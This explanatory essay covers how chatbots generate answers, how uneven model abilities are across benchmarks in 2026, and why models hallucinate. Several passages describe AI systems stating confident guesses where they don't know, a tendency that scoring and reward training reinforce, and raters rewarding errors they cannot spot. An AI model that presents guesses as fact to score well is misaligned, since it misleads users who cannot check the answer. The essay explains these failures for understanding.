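# What large language models do well and badly, and how product marketing obscures it

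## How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots, consumer products that combine a language model with added instructions, tools, memory and safeguards. The models inside them solve some problems that specialists fail to solve and get some simple ones wrong, and their answers sound equally confident either way. Much of the explanation lies in how a model picks its words, how its makers trained it, and which version of the product the user has open.

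### From text to tokens to an answer

Before a model processes a message, software cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word or number. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words are usually split into several. John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four (fl, ug, el, horn). Capital letters and spaces also affect how text is split. Long numbers are split into several tokens too, which matters for files full of watch readings.

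The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an invented example, someone types "My resting heart rate went from 58 to 66 this month. Should I worry?" and the reply so far is "A rise like that is". Only four continuations have any real chance in this example.

| Next token | As computed | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
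| usually | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| probably | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| worth | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| a | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The software draws one token at random, weighted by these numbers, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a new set of probabilities. A 300-word answer takes about 400 such rounds. If the token drawn is "usually", the sentence may well end in "harmless", whereas after "worth" the likely ending is "mentioning to your doctor". With the probabilities in the first column, two people who send the identical message get the same token at this point about 36% of the time (0.50² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.05²). Their answers can then diverge further, because each later probability depends on the tokens before it. Such differences between answers to the same question are called sampling variation.

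The table's other columns show the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities, which favours the most likely token. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

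The temperature is not always set to zero, partly because some randomness helps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points to a technique in which a model solves a mathematics problem several times and the software combines the answers, with large gains in accuracy. Zero also does not guarantee identical answers. Chips round off decimals, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how a tiny rounding difference can change which token ranks first, which then changes the rest of the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this hardware noise hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but changed those between 0.2 and 0.8 a lot, so an answer is most fragile where the model has two or three plausible next tokens.

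*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the overall effect by sending identical prompts repeatedly. At temperature zero, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Both models are old and small, and a new text can contain the same advice in other words, so these figures are better evidence of variation in wording than in substance. Still, a screenshot of one answer shows only one of many the model could have given to the same prompt.

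### What the training rewards

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of real text, computes probabilities for the next token, and incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over a very large body of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as a lossy compression of the training data rather than a table of ready-made replies. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so it does not learn from a conversation the way a person would.

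After pretraining, a model continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers therefore train it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on human ratings. Usually, people compare answers, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lin stresses that this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the polite assistant can't be removed to reveal a neutral model underneath. The method works for almost any kind of request, but a rating measures what a rater liked, and a rater who cannot spot an error may well reward it.

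The third kind of training needs no raters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums it up as "check the destination, skip the path". Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a program finds that three end in the right number. Training then makes the steps in those three more likely, and the model goes on to the next problem. Nobody has to demonstrate the right method, and the program can grade attempts by the million. (It can also reward a lucky route to the right number, since it looks only at the end.)

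This works where a program can decide what counts as right, such as whether a calculation matches the known result or code passes its tests. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that an open-ended request can have several valid answers, each of which may satisfy only part of what the user asked for. For example, there is no answer key for whether a particular man should worry about a heart rate of 66 beats a minute, given his age, his medicines and the cold he had last week.

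*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the reward and the training questions separately. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares replies to open-ended requests, models trained with an answer checker scored 29.9 after mathematics problems and 35.1 after questions from the web. Another model trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions scored 30.3. A model trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model scored 61.2. It also came close to the mathematics-trained model on mathematics and code, so the two kinds of training conflict less than one might expect. However, its score of 61.2 reflects a judge model's preferences and does not show that its advice is correct. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which reward models can be used on open-ended tasks that checkers can't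 handle but are less reliable.

### The product around the model

When someone types a message into a chatbot, the product puts hidden instructions from the company (the system prompt) in front of it to set the tone and the rules. The product also adds the conversation so far and perhaps notes about the user, then gives all of this text to the model. It may also offer the model tools, such as search. If the model's output contains a search request, the product runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues from there. Code execution works the same way. Without tools, a model asked for the average of 3,000 readings has to produce likely-looking digits, but with code execution it can write a short program and have a computer calculate the average.

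The additions can matter as much as the model. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual questions on which adding search results to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6% to 49.0%. Products also restrict answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was trained to refuse some political questions. The official app adds filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A downloaded copy has the trained refusals but not the filters.

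Lin distinguishes three kinds of chatbot "memory" by where the information is stored. Information learned in training is in the model's weights. Other information is in the current conversation. The rest is stored outside the model, in saved notes or a user profile for example, and the product copies selected items into the prompt. When a chatbot greets a user by name, the product has probably added the name this way.

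All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for ChatGPT's free plan. By the company's rule of thumb that is about 20,000 words, or 40 pages at 500 words a page. But *Pricing* put the free user's maximum input at roughly 12 pages, because the instructions, tools, memories, reasoning and reply also have to fit in the window. When a conversation outgrows the window, ChatGPT may offer to carry a summary into a new chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* warns that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of something the user wrote. The omission could be serious if, for example, the user had mentioned a drug allergy forty messages earlier.

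Two people who "asked ChatGPT" may not have used the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of about 21 November 2026, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, got GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and lowest-cost model in its family. Plus subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, with a slider for how much reasoning it did before answering. Plans more expensive than Plus added a higher reasoning level and access to GPT-6 Astra. Free users also had a "Think" button, which ran Luna for longer but did not switch to a stronger model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the August change that made Luna the free default as more chats with a weaker model.

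Paying does not guarantee a particular model either, because a subscriber who reaches a usage limit may continue the conversation with another one. The line-up also changes from month to month. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported another model for the Chat tab on 24 November. OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent, as the October entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) assigned free users GPT-6 Luna, while the free-plan FAQ still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in early December. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes how the company retuned that model in August to give more direct answers with less detail. A test result for "ChatGPT" therefore means little without the model, plan, reasoning level and date.

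### Ability, reliability and knowing when an answer is wrong

"Can it do this?" combines three questions: whether a model can do a task at all, how often it succeeds, and whether it can detect its own failures. One good answer shows that the model can do the task, but it is little evidence of how often the model succeeds and no evidence of whether it can detect its failures.

Researchers separate ability from reliability by running the same task many times. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time, independently on each try. Over three tries, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4³) and a 22% chance of succeeding every time (0.6³). In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on writing engineering simulations, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on the first measure and 77.1% on the second.

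The gap between completing a task once and completing it every time can be wide. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 tasks from business workflows, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time, so for about three-quarters of the tasks the outcome depended on the attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts and completed 46.89% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed only about one task in 50,000 all 20 times. Most of its successes came from tasks it always completed, and its failures were concentrated in the rest. Such failures are easier to manage because a user can in principle learn which tasks to avoid.

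Which model is better depends on what the user can check. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, while Opus solved 9. A programmer with a good set of tests can run Opus several times and keep the version that works. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer is better off with Astra because it is more consistent.

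Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For a task with success rate p, their consistency score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability did. The study predates the autumn 2026 models, and the gap may have narrowed since, but Kimi-K3's results show that it has not closed for every model.

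Whether a model can tell when it has failed depends partly on calibration, which is how closely its stated or perceived confidence matches how often it is right. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. But a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to double-check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a correct answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one. Chatbot replies rarely include a percentage, so users have to judge confidence by tone. Training separately affects how readily a model guesses.

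Users form a mental model of a chatbot, a set of working beliefs about what it can do and when it fails. Lin cites studies in which people mistook text generation for search, or misunderstood what each kind of memory stores. Someone who believes a chatbot looks everything up will read a precise figure as a quotation from a source, when it may be a likely-looking string of tokens.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind are hardest to correct when people ask about unstructured personal data, meaning their own records in mixed, incomplete or unorganised form, such as a watch export, some clinic notes and a photographed lab report. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, but a person who uploads years of heart readings and asks what they mean cannot test the reply and will probably ask only once.

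## What language models do well and badly in late 2026

In 2025 a Google model, Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It worked in ordinary language and kept to the 4.5-hour time limit. But the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, read 50.1% correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites the two results together as an example of "jagged intelligence".

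Language models' scores have risen in both mathematics and clock reading, but much more in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

### Can the models read a clock yet?

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, testing 11 models and five people on 180 clock faces. The people read 89.1% of the faces correctly and the best model 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for the best model. By 16 September 2026, the leaderboard had grown to 36 models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol with 66.7% (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Safar keeps the full set of clocks private (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*), so the gains probably don't come from memorised answers.

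In September, then, the leading model still misread one face in three. But GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July, and the figure is older than Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't settle how December's strongest models would do. "AI can't tell the time" was a fair summary in 2025 and is now too strong. (Five people are a thin baseline for humanity, though a gap of 24 points is wide enough that a few more volunteers would hardly close it.)

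To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, work out where each one points and convert the angles into a time. IPTC-UPM, a Madrid research centre that worked on one of the clock studies, describes these steps in *IPTC Research Included in the 2026 AI Index* (2026). An error at any step makes the answer wrong. For example, if a clock shows 2:35 and a model finds both hands but mixes them up, it will report something like 7:13.

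In an older version of the leaderboard, on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, some models scored lower when they reasoned for longer before answering. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which reason for longer, both scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version. ClockBench hypothesizes that the task requires reasoning within the image rather than in text. If so, a long chain of written reasoning may do little good if the model has already misread the clock's hands. By September, however, a model at its maximum reasoning setting was in the lead.

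Other image tasks give quite different results, so "good at images" is too broad a category to guide anyone. On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models look at about 20 photographs of an apartment and draw its floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model led Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, but answered only 103 of its 161 tasks correctly on all three attempts. Examining the images more didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol to inspect and measure them, and finished one point ahead.

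### Measuring jaggedness

An ability profile is jagged when success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another that people would consider similar. People expect success to carry over because their own abilities tend to go together. A person who can win an Olympiad medal, for example, can also read a clock. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to quantify this unevenness. It defines jaggedness as the degree to which a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern, so a model that matches that pattern counts as smooth.

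The method starts from a list of tasks, and each way of choosing them has drawbacks. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, needs only ten to twenty categories but may omit abilities that people don't have. Practical skills such as coding mean more to users, but one official European catalogue lists about 14,000. Morris and colleagues also consider listing what people currently use AI for, which would interest policymakers but would always be out of date.

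For each task, the calculation takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. To stop one vastly superhuman result from swamping the rest, the method caps z at a limit such as plus or minus 3. The z-scores together form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation, where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the average z:

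J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. The first test is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which humans average 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which humans average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8%.

| Model | Maths score | z | Puzzle score | z | Average z | J |
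|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in roughly the top 3% of people at the maths and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but much more at the puzzles, so its abilities became more even and J fell by about 0.6.

The example illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to support a finding about Gemini. J also depends partly on the tests. AIME has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of 2.50, while a perfect score on the puzzles gives only 1.57. Even a model that got everything right on both tests would have a J of 0.47 and count as somewhat jagged. The baselines also differ, since the maths scores are compared with an expert group's and the puzzle scores are not.

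Any such index also inherits faults in its benchmarks. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. But the chart behind these figures has the axis label "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 items that a detection method ranks as most suspicious. If that is the meaning here, the 42% applies only to those 50 questions, and the rate for GSM8K as a whole could be far lower.

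The profile is more useful to users than the index, because a J of 1.5 doesn't show which tasks to avoid. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers show users the profiles, but concede that this might confuse them. They distinguish the jaggedness that benchmarks measure from the jaggedness that users perceive, which depends on the interface, the available tools and how well the user writes prompts. They expect jaggedness to last but allow that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system would fix its own weaknesses.

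### Consultants with GPT-4, and what came after

The word "jagged" caught on after an experiment with GPT-4, now a very old model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. One group of 18 tasks, about developing and launching a new shoe, was within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more than 40% better.

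Another assignment, just outside the range of what GPT-4 could do, asked the consultants to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes that changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. About 84% of those working without GPT-4 reached the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those using it. The researchers had picked this task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the difference is not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants in general. It does show that capable people can do worse with a good tool than without it, and that many of them didn't recognise that they should distrust it on this task. Morris and colleagues conclude that how hard a task seems to a person doesn't predict whether AI can do it.

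GPT-6 might not fail the same assignment. Later evidence comes mostly from models working alone. Stanford HAI points out that most widely used benchmarks leave people out, and describes a proposal for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and a model solve the task together. Without such evaluations, new scores can show the limits of what a model can do, but not whether its users notice when a task exceeds them.

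Tests show that models are still uneven at professional work. In those that Stanford HAI collected on tax, mortgages, corporate finance and legal reasoning, models scored between 60% and 90%. The result was much lower in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, also about tax, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. *DAYJOB* requires models to investigate a client's records and find issues that the client may have overlooked, which is closer to an accountant's daily work. The pass mark is also high. An attempt that meets 90% of the grading criteria fails because it needs to meet 95%, so failed attempts aren't necessarily useless.

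A sales test by the software company Rox shows how much the scoring rule matters. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models averaged 85% to 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the work. These numbers are compatible. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 88% of the time, it will meet all ten 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰). An advertiser could accurately quote the average, and a critic could accurately quote the completion rate. Someone who plans to correct the output should care more about the average, but someone who plans to send it straight to a customer needs the completion rate.

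### Unevenness within one job

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools, succeeded without human help when the company's own researchers used them between 1 August and 18 October. The agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. EconoTimes summarises the results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

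The type of task made much more difference than its length. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a gap of 11 points. The gap between the two kinds of work was 54 points, though an outsider would probably consider both "computer work at an AI company" and expect similar results.

Both long-task figures had risen sharply since March, from 23% and 13%. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise alone doesn't show that the agents improved. The same caution applies to the 25%, because the agents will look weaker than they are if researchers delegate only their hardest serving problems. These figures are also OpenAI's estimates of its own product.

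*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) restates OpenAI's 25% success rate in its summary line as agents that "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But OpenAI measured success without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it once, which most employers would not call a failure.

### How quickly a list of weaknesses goes out of date

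ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize lists the July scores in *Results* and covers September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, gives Claude's November score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's November figure for GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

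| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | under 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

A spring article that cited these games as proof that AI can't handle anything new was wrong by autumn. The test's makers were also wrong to expect that even a model that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra, running on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The games remain a narrow test, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize doesn't present the result as a sign of general human-level ability.

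The weakness also didn't disappear from every product at once. ARC Prize lists scores of 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7 in late September and 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, in October. GPT-5.6 Luna, which free ChatGPT users got in November, has no score on these games. On the previous generation of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, it scored 59.6%, while GPT-6 scored 95.0%. So a newspaper report about what "AI" can now do may be true of a model most of its readers have never used.

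Other weaknesses have shrunk at a similar pace. In the tests that Stanford HAI collected, accuracy at operating a computer rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy. A benchmark stops being informative as scores approach 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR.

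### Testing the explanations

A likely explanation is that models do well at what they have often seen in training. Image generators are not chatbots, but they also learn from existing material and show the effect clearly. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for three clocks without specifying a time, and 67% of the pictures had all three at 10:10. When the request specified three other times in digits, the 20 current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures.

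Language models show a similar bias towards the familiar. In Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), a Chinese test, models drew words and phrases by writing graphics code, and other models guessed what the drawings showed. Conventional words scored between 70 and 87 points, while counter-intuitive combinations scored 34 at most. Most guesses at "mouse chases cat" were wrong, and none of the models recognised a cat cleaning up after a human. Every model drew "special-forces tourism", Chinese slang for cramming a trip into very little time, as soldiers in camouflage. Since models did both the drawing and the guessing, a low score may reflect a biased guess at a sound drawing, but that would still be a bias towards the familiar.

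But training data can't be a fixed limit. ARC Prize designed its games to be unfamiliar, and models' scores still rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Developers may have trained models on similar games, which would make the explanation partly right. The explanation would then be only that models are bad at whatever nobody has trained them on yet, which is true but doesn't predict much.

Another explanation is that models excel where a program can grade their training attempts. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make a model's abilities more uneven by improving it on specific tasks. Mathematics fits this explanation, and so does software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the best scores rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

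Clock reading doesn't fit so well with the theory that models do best where answers can be checked, because a program that draws a clock can also record the exact time shown. Illingworth makes this point and argues that the gap narrowed because somebody had turned clock reading into a benchmark. Researchers have also raised accuracy considerably by training a model on photographs of clocks in everyday settings. Checkable answers therefore seem to make a weakness quick to fix once a developer tries, but they don't guarantee that a developer has already fixed it. OpenAI's serving code doesn't fit the theory well either, since tests can check code, though it is harder to test whether software stays fast and stable under real traffic than whether it runs.

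Missing context has the best experimental support, because ARC Prize tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with and without it. On the standard setup, the model could carry only its own notes from one step to the next. The adapted setup also preserved its hidden reasoning, and the model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. The amount of reasoning mattered far less on the adapted setup. Across six reasoning settings, from none to maximum, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one.

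The same dispute had come up in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI blamed the 7.8% score on a setup that discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and reran the test with the reasoning kept. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes models comparable. In its view, the standard setup contains everything needed to solve the games and leaves the choice of what to write down to the model. So one could equally describe the weakness as poor note-taking. Chatbot users meet the same problem when a conversation outgrows the context window.

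But adding information doesn't always help. Cazzaniga also described in words where each clock hand should point, and the current models did no better than with digits (30% against 34%). With a drawing of the correct dial, they got all three clocks right in 75% of pictures. The drawing showed the same positions as the words, so the form of the information made the difference.

None of the three explanations would have let anyone predict OpenAI's 79% and 25%. They are more useful for deciding what to try when a model fails, such as supplying what is missing, perhaps in another form, or moving the task to a setting where something can check the result.

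### Everyday tasks

The table applies this to common uses of a chatbot. The evidence is uneven, and the scores in different rows are not comparable.

| Task | Evidence from 2026 | What success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Voters who compared replies barely separated the four top companies' models in March (Stanford HAI) | The user knows what the text should say and can judge it |
| Explaining | Models have reached or approached the human baseline on PhD-level science questions (Stanford HAI) | The subject has a settled answer |
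| Summarising | OpenAI's warning about omissions in ChatGPT's summaries of long chats | The user checks details that matter against the original |
| Coding | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but 25% of serving-code tasks (EconoTimes) | Good tests exist and someone runs them |
| Reading images | Gemini 4 Carbon was right three times out of three on 103 of 161 scientific tasks (Artificial Analysis) | The answer doesn't hang on one fine measurement |
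| Exact records | The best model passed 10.8% of attempts at tax work from client files (Surge AI) | The files are complete, code does the arithmetic and a person reviews the result |
| Current facts | Search results made an older model much more accurate in the test that Lin cites | Search is on, and the user opens the source |
| Personal judgements | Models completed close to none of the judgement-heavy revenue-operations work (EconoTimes) | The user supplies the circumstances and can reject the advice |

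The drafting row uses votes from Arena, a website where people compare two replies and choose the one they prefer. The 22-point gap between the first and fourth companies means that voters would choose the first company's reply over the fourth's about 53% of the time. The votes are useful to someone choosing a product for writing letters, but they don't show whether the letters are accurate. The row on current facts has the weakest evidence, because its test used GPT-4, an older model. The row on personal judgements uses sales work only as a stand-in, because no benchmark has correct answers for decisions about someone's own life.

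Illingworth gives a small example of how such advice goes wrong. When he asked how to build a community for his paying subscribers, Claude proposed a Discord server, an always-open group chat, and described it as low maintenance. He judged that it would need hundreds of active people and a lot of his own time, and he didn't build it. The proposal contained nothing a fact-checker could mark as false, but he hadn't stated in the prompt how many hours he could spare. He caught the problem because he had run communities for twenty years. A beginner would have received much the same plan and had less reason to doubt it.

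## Why chatbots guess when they do not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such answers hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They call it abstention when a model says that it doesn't know or can't do a task, as DeepSeek-V3 could have done here.

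The paper's explanation has two parts. Pretraining makes certain errors likely even if every sentence in the training text is true. The guessing survives later training because most of the tests developers compete on give a model no credit for admitting that it does not know.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Pretraining fits a model to the patterns in text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. No such pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from a million others. But a date nearly always follows the words "his birthday is", so the model spreads its probability over the dates and the software draws one. If the person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the date will be right about one time in 365.

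Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones picked at random. A language model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The proof shows that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (valid responses ÷ false responses) − δ

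For birthdays the model has never seen, it can sort valid responses from wrong ones only by chance, so the first term is 2 × 50%, or 100%. The second term is about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. It tends to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. The model will therefore get nearly all of these birthdays wrong.

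The number of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text can be used to estimate how many facts the model has missed. The statistic goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result, without prompts or the option to abstain. The newer theorem also subtracts a correction that depends on the amount of data. With a million training examples, the correction is 12 percentage points, more than half of the 20%, but with a billion it is only half a point.

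Some hallucinations have causes other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, but there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't receive each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

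The proof does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions from a fixed list, do arithmetic with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else, and it would never hallucinate. Pretraining rewards imitating human writing, which such a program would do poorly, but developers don't have to stop at pretraining.

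### Why a guess pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 people it knows nothing about will get about one right and 364 wrong, and it will still rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

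Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its guidelines "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. The automatic checkers that developers use in training can create the same incentive, since a checker that accepts only the right number gives no credit for "I don't know".

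Later training can also harm calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to pick a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

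p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two-thirds.)

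India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream AI benchmarks to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. They doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would change much while most other tests reward guessing.

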